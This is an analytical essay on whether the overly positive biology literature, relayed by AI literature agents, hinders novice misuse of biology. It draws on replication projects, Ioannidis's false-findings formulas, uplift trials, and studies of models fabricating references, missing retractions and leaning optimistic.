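# Does Overly Positive Biological Literature Protect Against AI-Assisted Misuse?

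## The argument and what it assumes

Publication bias is the tendency of scientists and journals to write up and publish positive results more often than negative ones. It affects biology as well as other sciences, and it makes experiments look easier and more reliable than they are to anyone who learns a field by reading. AI systems now do a good deal of that reading for people. A literature agent is an AI system that searches, reads and combines scientific papers to answer a question, and it works from the same biased published record. The most common literature agents are the "deep research" tools that AI companies offer.

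Biosecurity specialists worry that AI agents could help someone with no scientific training use biology to do harm. Publication bias may be a reason to worry less. If papers overstate what works and the agent repeats them, the would-be attacker will follow advice that fails. The opposing view is that a capable agent can allow for the overstatement and work out what really succeeds. The disagreement depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

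### What goes missing from the record

A null result is an experiment that did not show the effect it was testing for. Many null results end up unpublished, in what the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the "file drawer". In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that scientists had little reason to record failures as long as finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. In one body of social-science experiments that Lee cites, researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of their null results, so journals had no chance to reject them.

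Suppose, for example, that 100 laboratories each try a different method for making baker's yeast grow faster, and 20 of the methods work. The laboratories publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so the literature contains 18 successes and 8 failures. A reader who counts papers will conclude that such methods work 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

The published successes will probably also look bigger than they are. A measurement that overstates a gain by chance is more likely to be published than one that understates it, so the average published gain exceeds the average real gain. This excess is called effect-size inflation, and researchers detect it through replication, which means running a new experiment to test whether an earlier finding holds.

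Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a paper about AI systems that carry out research, tries to measure the distortion with one number, the "null result gap". This is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are actually true (Chauhan estimates roughly 0.92 minus 0.36 for psychology). The number is useful, but it reflects only false claims in print, not failures that were never published. In the yeast example every published success is genuine, so the gap is zero, yet the reader still badly misjudges the odds.

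Papers can also understate how hard a result was to get, a distortion that no count of papers would reveal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, examined the 2010 article in which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a self-replicating bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. Two sentences in the article mention difficulties with one step, which the team eventually overcame. In interviews, the scientists said that the step had routinely failed for two years and that the person responsible for it had considered abandoning the project. The result was real, but for someone trying to copy a technique, omitting the extent of such difficulties probably does more damage than an inflated average.

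### The four premises

Nobody seems to have published the protective argument in full. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye come closest, arguing that articles give readers a false impression that problems are easily overcome and concluding that fears of malicious copying "seem exaggerated". But they wrote before large language models arrived, and they do not separate biased reporting from the lack of hands-on skill. Recent work on AI and bioterrorism does not obviously rely on the idea. In the executive summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) lists three key technical barriers to an attack, and distorted literature is not among them.

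Assembled from claims that different people defend for different purposes, the argument runs as follows.

1. Published biology overstates success.
2. Literature agents pass the overstatement on to their users.
3. A novice, meaning a person without the laboratory training needed to judge technical advice, cannot detect the overstatement and fails because of it.
4. Neither the agent nor the user can correct it cheaply.

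Overstatement in the literature is the least controversial of these assumptions. Lee and Chauhan both start from it, but they treat it as damage to science that should be repaired, and neither presents it as a safeguard.

There is less support for the claim that agents pass on the literature's positive bias. Chauhan argues that a search built around a hypothesis tends to turn up abstracts that support it, since null results often describe the same work in different language, and that a language model then turns mixed evidence into a confident summary. Chauhan's figures for the size of each step are rounded estimates from related research, not measurements of a working system. Lee explicitly calls the inheritance of positive bias a hypothesis. His proposed test would give language models the starting details of several hundred finished clinical trials, hide the outcomes, and check whether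 the models' predicted odds of success are too high.

The best-known defender of the claim about novices is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), she points out that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. This is a persuasive reason to think novices won't notice bad advice. But premise 3 is also that the novice *fails*, which is more open to doubt, because a novice who believes an inflated claim will find out at the bench that something is wrong, though it will be hard to know what. Lee divides failures into those where the method was flawed, those where a sound experiment showed that the effect is absent, and those where nobody can tell. For a beginner, nearly every failure falls into the last group. The overstated claim may end the project or only delay it, depending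 on whether the beginner gives up, tries again or describes the problem to the agent.

Chauhan argues that correction is difficult because a system cannot retrieve null results that nobody indexed. This premise depends heavily on the word "cheaply", since anyone can correct a published claim by repeating the experiment often enough. The obstacle is serious if that takes two years of continuous work, as it did at the Venter Institute, but there is hardly any obstacle if it takes one more question to the agent.

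### Where the counterargument applies

The counterargument is that agents need not pass on the literature's overstatement of success, and that correcting it does not require many resources. This is consistent with novices being poor judges.

The simplest correction is discounting, which means lowering one's confidence in a published claim to allow for known overstatement. The yeast example shows that this can work without access to any unpublished results. An agent with good estimates of the publication rates can divide 18 published successes by 0.9 to get 20, and 8 published failures by 0.1 to get 80, which gives the true success rate of 20%. Premise 2 fails if the agent does this unprompted, because it then doesn't pass the overstatement on, and premise 4 fails if the agent does it when the user asks, because correction then takes little effort.

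The calculation is only as accurate as the publication rates it uses. If the agent assumes that laboratories publish one failure in four, it will infer 32 failures instead of 80 and estimate a success rate of 38%, nearly double the true rate. Even a perfect estimate would not reveal what the 72 laboratories that didn't publish tried or why it didn't work. Learning that requires reconstruction, which means inferring what works or fails when nobody published the failures.

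With discounting alone, an agent can warn a novice that a method probably works less often than the papers suggest. The warning may steer the novice away from a poor choice, but it does not repair a plan. Reconstruction could repair one, so it is the more serious threat to the protective argument, and presumably also harder to do. Either way, the correction has to reach the user. A common measure here is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the stated thing turns out true. An agent that gives a 20% chance to things that succeed one time in five is well calibrated. If it reaches that estimate but writes optimistic instructions without stating it, it has not helped the novice judge the plan.

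### Compared with a novice who has no AI

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that AI misleads anyone who was not misled before. People who read the papers without AI encounter the same overstated claims. The open question is whether AI maintains, increases or removes this existing obstacle.

Uplift is the standard term for the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using AI, compared with the same person without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) uses the related term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond existing tools such as the internet, and shows how easily researchers can fail to isolate it. One early study gave small groups of students with no scientific training access to language models and concluded that the models would make dangerous knowledge widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using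 the internet alone. When researchers at RAND, an American think-tank, included such a group, the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. Those models are now old, but studies of uplift still need a comparison group that uses only the internet.

Nobody can watch the same person learn the same thing for the first time both with and without a model, so the practical substitute is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. They found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks (5.2% with models, 6.6% without). A few people in the internet-only group did complete them, so whatever obstacle the published record presents did not stop everyone.

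A trial of this kind measures the net effect of everything AI does, and AI does more than relay claims. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a familiar protein in a public database and making little sense of the results. A chatbot could have explained the terms immediately. A novice without AI therefore faces at least two hurdles, finding and understanding the material and then not being misled by it, and AI may well lower one without changing the other. Invented numbers for a harmless project show how the two combine, assuming for simplicity that the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply.

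| Situation | Chance of assembling a plan | Chance of getting past a misleading claim | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| AI leaves the novice worse off | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| AI leaves the obstacle standing | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| AI lowers the obstacle | 60% | 30% | 18% |

The combination of biased papers and AI adds protection only if the novice ends up worse off. This could happen if a fluent summary strips out caveats that the novice would have seen in the original papers, or if the novice stops consulting other sources. But the effect has to be large, because with these numbers AI must halve the chance of getting past the misleading claim just to cancel out its help with planning.

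When the obstacle remains, the novice is as misled as before but succeeds twice as often. All four premises can hold in that case, and AI still raises the risk. The biggest gap in the protective argument, as people would naturally state it, is that it shows at most that one old obstacle survives.

Many people argue that AI lowers the obstacles to misuse. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that language models can help inexperienced users search the literature, troubleshoot, and replace know-how that once took decades to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that count on such know-how as a barrier may create a false sense of security. But they mainly dispute the idea that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse, and they could be right about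 that without settling whether biased papers do.

### Other reasons why AI advice goes wrong

An AI system can give bad advice for reasons unrelated to publication bias, and writers on the subject often confuse the different causes.

One is fabrication, where a model makes something up. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. Of about 24,500 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Fifty of the passages had carried a fake reference in print, so a model that was repeating errors in the literature might have given the same fake again. The models rarely did so and generally invented a different one, which looks much more like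 fabrication than repetition of published errors.

Topaz and colleagues tested the models without web search and suggest that connecting a model to a database of real papers may reduce fabrication. This would do nothing about publication bias, because an agent that finds a real paper, cites it correctly and accurately reports its inflated claim still misleads the user.

*Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) uses "hallucination" for both inherited bias and fabrication. It says that models replicate and amplify biases in their training data, but its example is a legal brief with fictitious case citations, which did not come from bias in the law reports. Chauhan makes a similar slip by offering studies of fabricated references as a sign that the amplification of publication bias is already visible, though Chauhan concedes that these studies do not prove the whole mechanism.

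The other cause is missing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 article on synthetic biology, stresses that nobody can get it just by reading journal articles. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye give an example from the synthetic-cell project, in which two researchers worked side by side on the same procedure with the same reagents. One got 2,000 successful colonies and the other got 20, though he believed he was doing exactly what she did.

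Tacit knowledge can be hard to distinguish from the effects of publication bias, and Lee blurs the two when he describes an expert's memory of unpublished failures as tacit knowledge. A rough test is whether an expert's advantage would remain if every laboratory published every failure. The researcher who got 2,000 colonies would still have had hers, because it came from manual skill. But the team could have written down a list of the approaches it had tried and dropped, so that list is at least the kind of thing an agent might infer from text.

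The same care applies to the trial by Hong and colleagues. Joe Torres, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. His remark is relevant to whether novices can spot bad advice, but it is not evidence that the models learned their mistakes from an over-positive literature, since the study did not trace the errors to any source.

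## How far published biology overstates what works

The protective argument depends on the premise that published biology overstates success. Since 2013, several large teams have tested this by repeating published experiments and seeing how many give the same result. They found plenty of overstatement, but it takes several forms, and someone who wants a practical result can cope with some of them much better than others.

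### How selection distorts the record

The yeast example in the previous section assumed that every experiment gives the right answer, so only the missing failures misled the reader. But real experiments can miss an effect that exists or show one that doesn't, which is called a false positive. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Biologists usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, while power varies greatly with sample size and effect size.

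Suppose that biologists test 100 hypotheses, 20 of which are true, in experiments with a power of 0.4. They will detect 8 of the 20 real effects. Of the 80 false hypotheses, 5% will look true by chance, which adds 4 false positives.

| Result | Effect is real | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Null | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The laboratories get a positive result 12% of the time. If they publish every positive result but only one null result in 20, then for every 100 experiments the literature will contain 12 positive results and, on average, 4.4 null ones. Someone who counts papers will see a success rate of about 73%.

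Published biology can overstate what works without anyone cheating. A scientist decides that a failed experiment isn't worth writing up, or leaves a disappointing measurement out of a paper that is already long. An editor prefers the more surprising of two manuscripts. Another laboratory tries to repeat a published finding, can't, and keeps quiet to avoid a quarrel.

Publishing all 88 null results would correct the reader's idea of how often such experiments succeed, but it would not remove the 4 false positives, which make up a third of the positive results. The share of positive findings that are false can be much higher than the 5% false-positive rate, and *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* partly blames unrepeatable research on how few biomedical papers take account of this difference. The null results aren't fully trustworthy either,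 since 12 of the 88 come from experiments that missed a real effect.

The general formula for the share of positive findings that are true comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He calls this share the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those scientists test, α is the false-positive rate, and β is the chance of missing a real effect, so the power is 1 − β. In the example, R is 20/80, or 0.25, α is 0.05, and β is 0.6. The formula gives 0.10/0.15, or 67%, which matches the 8 true findings among 12 positives.

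Ioannidis then adds a term for bias, u. This is the share of analyses that should have come out null but that researchers report as findings anyway, for instance because they tried several analyses and kept the one that worked. The formula becomes:

PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

If u is 0.1 in the example, researchers turn a tenth of the 88 null results into apparent successes. Positive findings rise from 12 to about 21, and only 44% of them are true, so a fairly small amount of bias has made a positive finding more likely to be false than true.

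In Ioannidis's model, findings are less reliable where studies or effects are small, or where scientists test many hypotheses with little reason to favour any of them. He also expects more false findings where methods are flexible, researchers have money or reputation at stake, and many teams compete on the same question. Much of laboratory biology is done under these conditions.

But the formula can't show how much of biology is wrong, because nobody knows the right values of R and u. If half the hypotheses in the example were true instead of a fifth, 89% of the positive findings would be true before allowing for bias. Critics have called the model's assumptions pessimistic, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although many real effects are just small. Ioannidis (2007) stressed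 in a reply to two critics that his own examples ranged from 85% credible down to 0.1%, depending on the type of research. Finding out where a particular field falls in that range requires repeating the experiments.

### Why published effects are too large

Expected effect-size inflation depends on the size of the experiment. A result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is large enough to stand out from chance error. In a small experiment, this cut-off can be higher than the true effect, in which case any significant result overstates the effect.

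Suppose a supplement makes yeast grow 10% faster, and many laboratories test it in experiments with a power of 0.4. With the standard two-sided test at the 5% level, a laboratory must measure a gain of at least 11.5% to get a significant result, so one that measured the true 10% would record a failure. The laboratories that get significant results would report an average gain of 15.7%. All of them would have overestimated the effect, even though they measured it honestly. Larger experiments reduce the problem, and at a power of 0.8 the average reported gain would be only 11.2%.

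If a set of effects were all real and chance selection at a power of 0.4 were the only source of bias, replications should find effects roughly a third smaller than the original experiments did. Much greater shrinkage would mean that the original experiments had lower power, that other biases were at work, that some of the effects did not exist, or that the replications went wrong.

### Repeating the experiments

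The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Outside experts reviewed each protocol before laboratory work began, and the organisers committed to publishing every result, so publication bias could not affect the replications. They managed to complete 50 experiments from 23 papers. Many experiments measured more than one outcome, such as tumour size and how long the animal survived, which gave 158 effects to compare.

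*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) shows that, among effects the original papers reported as positive, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than the median in the originals. The replication effect was smaller in 92% of the comparisons.

How many of the experiments replicated depends on the criterion. About 79% of the positive effects pointed in the same direction as before, but half would do so if every effect were noise. Under a stricter criterion, a statistically significant effect in the same direction, 42 of 97 effects (43%) replicated. Given the size of the replications, the team would have expected about 87% to do so if the original results had been accurate. Seven effects were significant in the opposite direction. Errington and colleagues also applied five tests together and counted an effect as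 successfully replicated if it passed at least three. By that measure, 40% of positive effects succeeded, compared with 80% of null effects. Selection in favour of positive results would produce this kind of difference, though the comparison included only 15 null effects.

An 85% reduction is much larger than the roughly one-third expected from chance selection at moderate power, so something else must also have contributed. Weak protection against bias in the original work is a likely factor. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported keeping the people who took measurements from knowing which animals got the treatment (blinding), and only one reported assigning animals to groups at random. The published effect sizes were still somewhat informative, since effects that were large in the original papers tended to be larger in the replications too, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

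Cancer papers in leading journals may be unusual, because their editors want striking results. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead sampled more typical biomedical papers. Its organisers searched for work by Brazilian institutions from 1998 to 2017 that used one of three common techniques: a dye test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. They picked 60 experiments and assigned each to three laboratories.

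The laboratories completed 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that could not see the results rejected 53 replications for reasons such as departures from the protocol or too few samples, which left 90 replications of 45 experiments for the main analysis. In the team's revised figures, between 20% and 44% of experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The 20% are experiments whose combined replications showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the 44% are those whose original result fell within the range that the replications predicted.

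The Brazilian team's replications also gave a smaller effect in 41 of 45 experiments, and the median difference between treated and untreated groups fell from 80% in the original papers to 8%. Some of this drop was inevitable because the team chose only experiments with significant results, as journals do. When the team excluded replications that were too imprecise to detect the original effect, success rates still ranged only from 26% to 38%.

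In eLife's interview *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, the project's organisers explain that they contacted the original authors but kept the replies out of the protocols, because they wanted to know how often a laboratory could repeat a finding from the published article alone. Of the large replication efforts, this one comes closest to the position of someone who has only the literature, although the people repeating the experiments were trained biologists who already used the techniques.

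The laboratories often disagreed, even though none of them knew the original result or had any reason to prefer one answer. But the original results generally differed more from the replications than the replications did from each other. Both the published claims and the difficulty of the work seem to have contributed to the failures, though it's unclear from the project exactly how much each did.

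### The claims that nobody followed up

Results from ReproSci, a project that checked research on how fruit flies fight infection, seem more encouraging. Its team read 400 papers from 1959 to 2011, picked out 1,006 major claims and looked for later evidence about each. They classed 61% as verified and 7% as challenged, while 24% had no published follow-up. The rest had partial or conflicting support.

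These numbers are hard to compare with those from the other projects. ReproSci assessed whether a conclusion was right, and a conclusion such as "this gene helps the fly resist infection" can be right even if the original paper greatly exaggerated how much it helps. The 61% also comes almost entirely from other published papers, which went through the same selection. One reviewer of *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, which sets out the project's statistics, suggested that researchers who test a known claim may tend to find what they expect, or find it easier to publish a confirmation than a contradiction. The authors agreed this was possible but said they still believed most of the verified claims were solid.

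Of the claims the project examined, 285 initially had no follow-up, and several laboratories tested 45 of these. The team had chosen 31 because other evidence made them look suspicious, and all 31 failed. It had chosen the other 14 because they were fairly easy to test, and 7 of those failed. In total, 38 of the 45 claims (84%) did not hold up.

Most of the 45 claims were on the list because someone doubted them, so it would be wrong to conclude that 84% of unchecked claims are false. The 14 easy claims are a better guide, but there are so few that the true failure rate for claims like them could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The testers knew which claims they suspected, which may have affected their judgement, and one of the project's leaders co-authored 44 of the 400 papers.

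The laboratories also tested the claims by other methods instead of repeating the original experiments. A negative result therefore means that the conclusion does not hold generally, but someone who followed the original procedure might still get the original result. For example, earlier researchers reported that flies unable to break down stray DNA switch on an immune defence. ReproSci's researchers used the same mutant flies, but the effect disappeared when they bred out another of the strain's chromosomes, and it did not appear in a different mutant. The original observation was probably accurate for those flies, but the explanation was wrong.

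Despite these limits, ReproSci shows how few warnings about irreproducible claims appear in the literature. Before the new tests, published work had contradicted only 31 of the 1,006 claims, or about 3%. The project's 38 failures more than doubled that total, and ReproSci estimates that between 10% and 20% of the claims are irreproducible. Many of the suspicions came from conversations among fly researchers who had heard that colleagues could not reproduce a result. Of the 31 suspicious claims, 26 had appeared in prestigious journals. A newcomer would have found no published objection to these claims, though a specialist might have known to avoid them.

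### False claims, smaller effects and unstated conditions

A failed replication can mean that the original claim was false. It can also mean that the effect is real but much smaller than the paper reported, so the new experiment could not detect it. Or the method may work well, but only under conditions the paper did not mention. In *What have we learned?*, an editorial on the cancer project, Rodgers and Collings (2021) warn that a failure to repeat an experiment does not show that the original was wrong, and that a success does not prove it right.

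The success rates of the cancer and Brazilian projects mix all of these. In the Brazilian project, the mix seemed to vary by technique. When measurements of gene activity failed to replicate, a common reason was that the new results varied too much for the laboratories to detect an effect. With the other two techniques, the replications were usually precise enough but the effects were closer to zero, so false or very narrow claims are the more likely explanation.

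The best evidence on experimental conditions that papers leave out comes from Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. They could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments they planned to repeat from the published paper alone. The papers left out details such as how densely to grow the cells, which version of a reagent to buy, or on which days to take measurements. When asked for protocol details, one original author replied that "a standard procedure was used". The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not answer for 32%.

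Such omissions seem to be normal. According to *Reproducibility2020*, methods in journal articles usually lack step-by-step instructions, and authors may write that they followed a method "as previously described" when they had changed it.

Filling in a protocol's missing details before starting was often not enough. Of the 76 cancer experiments that the team started, 51 needed changes to a protocol that experts had already reviewed, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one mouse experiment, the tumours grew but did not give off the light needed to track them. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a better schedule, and got the experiment to work. In another, too few cells took up a marker gene. The team tried new cells, new materials and suggestions from the original authors, but gave up without testing the original claim. *Experiments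 from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that work on four papers stopped without producing any results.

The 40% success rate excludes these abandoned experiments because it covers only those the team finished. For someone trying to use a published method, being unable to run it is also a failure, and arguably a more basic one than getting a disappointing number. But the team sometimes stopped because of cost or delay, so some of the unfinished experiments may have been feasible.

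### What would stop a practical project

The replication projects tested whether published findings are true. Someone with a practical aim, such as a brewer who wants beer to ferment faster, needs to know whether a plan will work, so overstatement that undermines a scientific paper may hardly affect the brewer.

A false claim stops the brewer only if the plan depends on it. Many claims in biology explain why something happens, and a person can use a procedure successfully while believing the wrong explanation, as bakers did with yeast for thousands of years. The researchers who reported that stray DNA sets off the flies' defences could have kept producing the same response in the same flies. But if the false claim is that an essential step works, the project will fail until the brewer finds a substitute.

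When an effect is real but smaller than published, its usefulness depends on how large a gain the brewer needs. Suppose a supplement is only worth using if it makes fermentation at least 5% faster. One with a published gain of 15.7% and a true gain of 10% is still worth using. But if the true gain is 85% below the published one, as in the cancer project, it is only 2.4% and the supplement is useless. Inflation as large as the replication projects found may therefore be as bad as a false claim, though moderate inflation can be harmless.

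Overstatement also compounds when a plan has several steps. If papers report that each of three steps works 90% of the time, the brewer will expect the whole plan to work 73% of the time. If each step really works 60% of the time, the plan will succeed only 22% of the time. This is probably the best argument that biased papers obstruct complicated projects, but it assumes a single attempt at each step. With two tries at each step, the chance of success rises to 59%, provided that the brewer can tell when a step has failed and can repeat it.

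Unstated conditions are the most serious obstacle, because they can stop a project even when the claim is true and the effect is large. They stopped professional laboratories that had funding, protocols that had been reviewed, and sometimes the original materials. A person without training would presumably do worse.

Unstated conditions are details missing from reports of successful experiments, and some of them are tacit knowledge. They are not mainly a result of publication bias, which is a difficulty for the argument that overly positive literature protects against misuse. Publishing failures would help only somewhat, by letting a reader compare ten failed attempts with one success and look for what was different. The replication projects provide good evidence of false and inflated claims, but those claims may not be what would stop someone trying to use the literature.

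The projects mostly tested new findings, while a practical plan can often use methods that many laboratories have relied on for years. These methods are more reliable because every laboratory that adopts one also tests it. If a method doesn't work, people stop using it, even if nobody publishes the failure.

The 100-hypothesis example shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose other laboratories repeat all 12 positive experiments once, with the same power and false-positive rate. On average, 3.2 of the 8 true findings and 0.2 of the 4 false ones will be positive again. Of the findings that are positive both times, 94% are true, up from 67% after the first experiment. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show more generally that even a little replication makes a finding much more likely to be true.

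The repetition has to succeed, though. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. A claim can be studied repeatedly and still be wrong. But laboratories that depend on a method every day notice when it stops giving usable results, and over time they learn which of the conditions missing from the first paper matter.

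The Brazilian project shows the difference between a method and a finding. Its three techniques were all in common use, and the organisers chose experiments that needed only commercially available materials. The committee rejected just two of the 143 replications solely because nobody could interpret the results. The techniques nearly always produced a measurement, and when a replication failed, it was usually because the originally reported effect was not reproduced.

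But even with these familiar techniques, laboratories departed from their written protocols in 95% of the replications. They often said they could not have foreseen the problem without direct experience of the cells or animals involved. An established method is reliable for people who know how to carry it out, but their success is much weaker evidence of how a beginner would do.

The 20% to 44% from Brazil is therefore not the chance that any given step in a practical plan will work. Rates like these are a reason to be cautious about a plan that depends on one striking new result. False or inflated claims are much less of a threat to a plan made up of established methods, although a beginner could still fail at every step for lack of skill.

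## How AI agents pass the overstatement on

Suppose a paper reports that a supplement makes yeast grow 15.7% faster, when the true gain is 10%. A novice who asks a literature agent about the supplement reads the agent's account instead of the paper, and the claim can change at four points. The first is training, when developers train a language model on a huge amount of text that includes scientific papers. The second is the agent's search for papers that match the question, and the third is its summary of what it finds. Some systems add a fourth, using a model to score several candidate answers and keep the best one.

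As explained in the first section, AI adds to the protection only if it leaves the novice worse off than reading the papers would. It therefore matters whether the overstatement shrinks, stays the same or grows at each stage.

### Training on mostly positive papers

The papers used to train a model are heavily skewed towards positive results. Lee cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results rose above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. A comparison of psychology papers suggests that selection explains much of this. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Lee expects a model trained on such papers to overestimate how often experiments succeed.

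An AI model trained on overly positive papers won't necessarily be too optimistic, because its training text also includes textbooks, critical reviews and news of failed drugs. Developers also adjust the model after the first round of training, usually by rewarding the answers that raters prefer, and this can make its judgements more or less optimistic.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 scenarios. The researchers asked each model for the chance of success and the chance of failure, which should add up to 100%, so a consistent departure from that total indicates a bias towards optimism or pessimism. Fourteen models leaned towards optimism, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards pessimism. Adjustment after the initial training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. Companies train their models on much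 the same scientific literature, so if positive papers were the main cause, we would expect the models to lean the same way. The differences between companies suggest that later adjustment matters at least as much as the literature.

### Forecasting results the models have not seen

Lee's proposed clinical-trial test would be more direct. It would use 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and give several models only the details known at the start of each trial, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed.

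A second experiment would also show models records of related trials: only successes, only failures, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee predicts that models shown only successes will forecast worse than models shown no records. If he is right, that would be good evidence that one-sided search results can mislead an agent.

The first experiment's design has two weaknesses. Completed trials often have published results, so a model may reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. The proposed measures are also poorly suited to detecting optimism. AUC reflects only how well a model ranks the trials from least to most likely to succeed, so adding the same amount to every estimate would leave it unchanged. Another measure is the spread of estimates for trials that failed, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too hopeful if judged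 only on failures. Someone who gives ten trials a 40% chance each, and sees four succeed, was not too optimistic about the other six. To detect optimism, researchers would need to compare the average estimate for all the trials with the actual success rate.

Nobody seems to have published a study using Lee's exact design. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came close in *CT Open*, and largely solved the memory problem. They wrote questions about 554 randomised drug trials whose results became public only after a cut-off date in 2025. Most of the questions were about whether a treatment did significantly better than the alternative. They used automated searches to exclude trials whose results had appeared earlier, and a manual check of 50 trials found only one doubtful case, involving a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

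Language models did poorly on these questions, and simple statistical methods matched and sometimes beat them. Evidence from similar completed trials helped the models only slightly and inconsistently, and letting them search on their own gave mixed results. *DeepImagine* (2026) also describes current models as poor at this task, and reports better forecasts after training a model on how changes in a trial's design affect its outcome.

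But a model that is too pessimistic about whether trials will succeed can be as inaccurate as one that is too optimistic, so comparing accuracy doesn't show which error is more common. Lee's hypothesis therefore still seems untested, although *CT Open* provides the kind of trials that a test would need.

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the registered plans for 36 studies, nearly all randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the most recent papers, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. For the three newest models, lines fitted to the forecasts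 and the reported effects had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would mean no systematic exaggeration. This suggests these models overstated effects only slightly.

Economics also has selective reporting, so these models presumably learned from a biased literature, yet their forecasts were only mildly inflated. Biology may be different, and Vivalt could include only studies whose results became public. But if the finding holds more widely, training may pass on much less overstatement than Lee expects.

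### Whether models remember that a paper was withdrawn

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously flawed or to break publishing rules. A retraction is an explicit public warning, so a model that misses retractions is unlikely to identify other claims whose failures were never published.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each of 217 widely publicised papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. They asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

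The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Almost two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. A claim can be true even if the paper behind it was unsound, so this figure isn't an error rate. One claim the model endorsed, about the earliest species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The answers were more cautious on some prominent health topics, and consistently cast doubt on three claims about COVID-19.

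In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this more directly by asking three newer models, without web access, whether 161 famous papers had been retracted. All of them had been, before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. They rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted, so they had learned something about retractions but usually failed to connect it with the right title and abstract.

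Thelwall then asked the same models whether published articles contained clear errors. Gemma 3 flagged almost every article, and GPT OSS flagged more than 90% of articles from most of the eight journals he checked. These results are no use for discounting a paper's claims, because flagging nearly every paper doesn't help the reader tell weak ones from strong ones.

These models are well behind the leading ones of 2026, and none could look anything up. The results are weak evidence of how an agent would do if it opened the journal's page, where a retraction notice normally appears.

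### Searching for papers that match the question

An agent often finds relevant papers by converting the question and the available abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their content, then picking the abstracts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Chauhan expects this to favour positive results because of how scientists word null ones. That may sometimes be true, but an abstract reporting that a supplement made no difference to yeast growth uses nearly the same words as one reporting that it helped, so both could rank highly when someone asks whether the supplement works.

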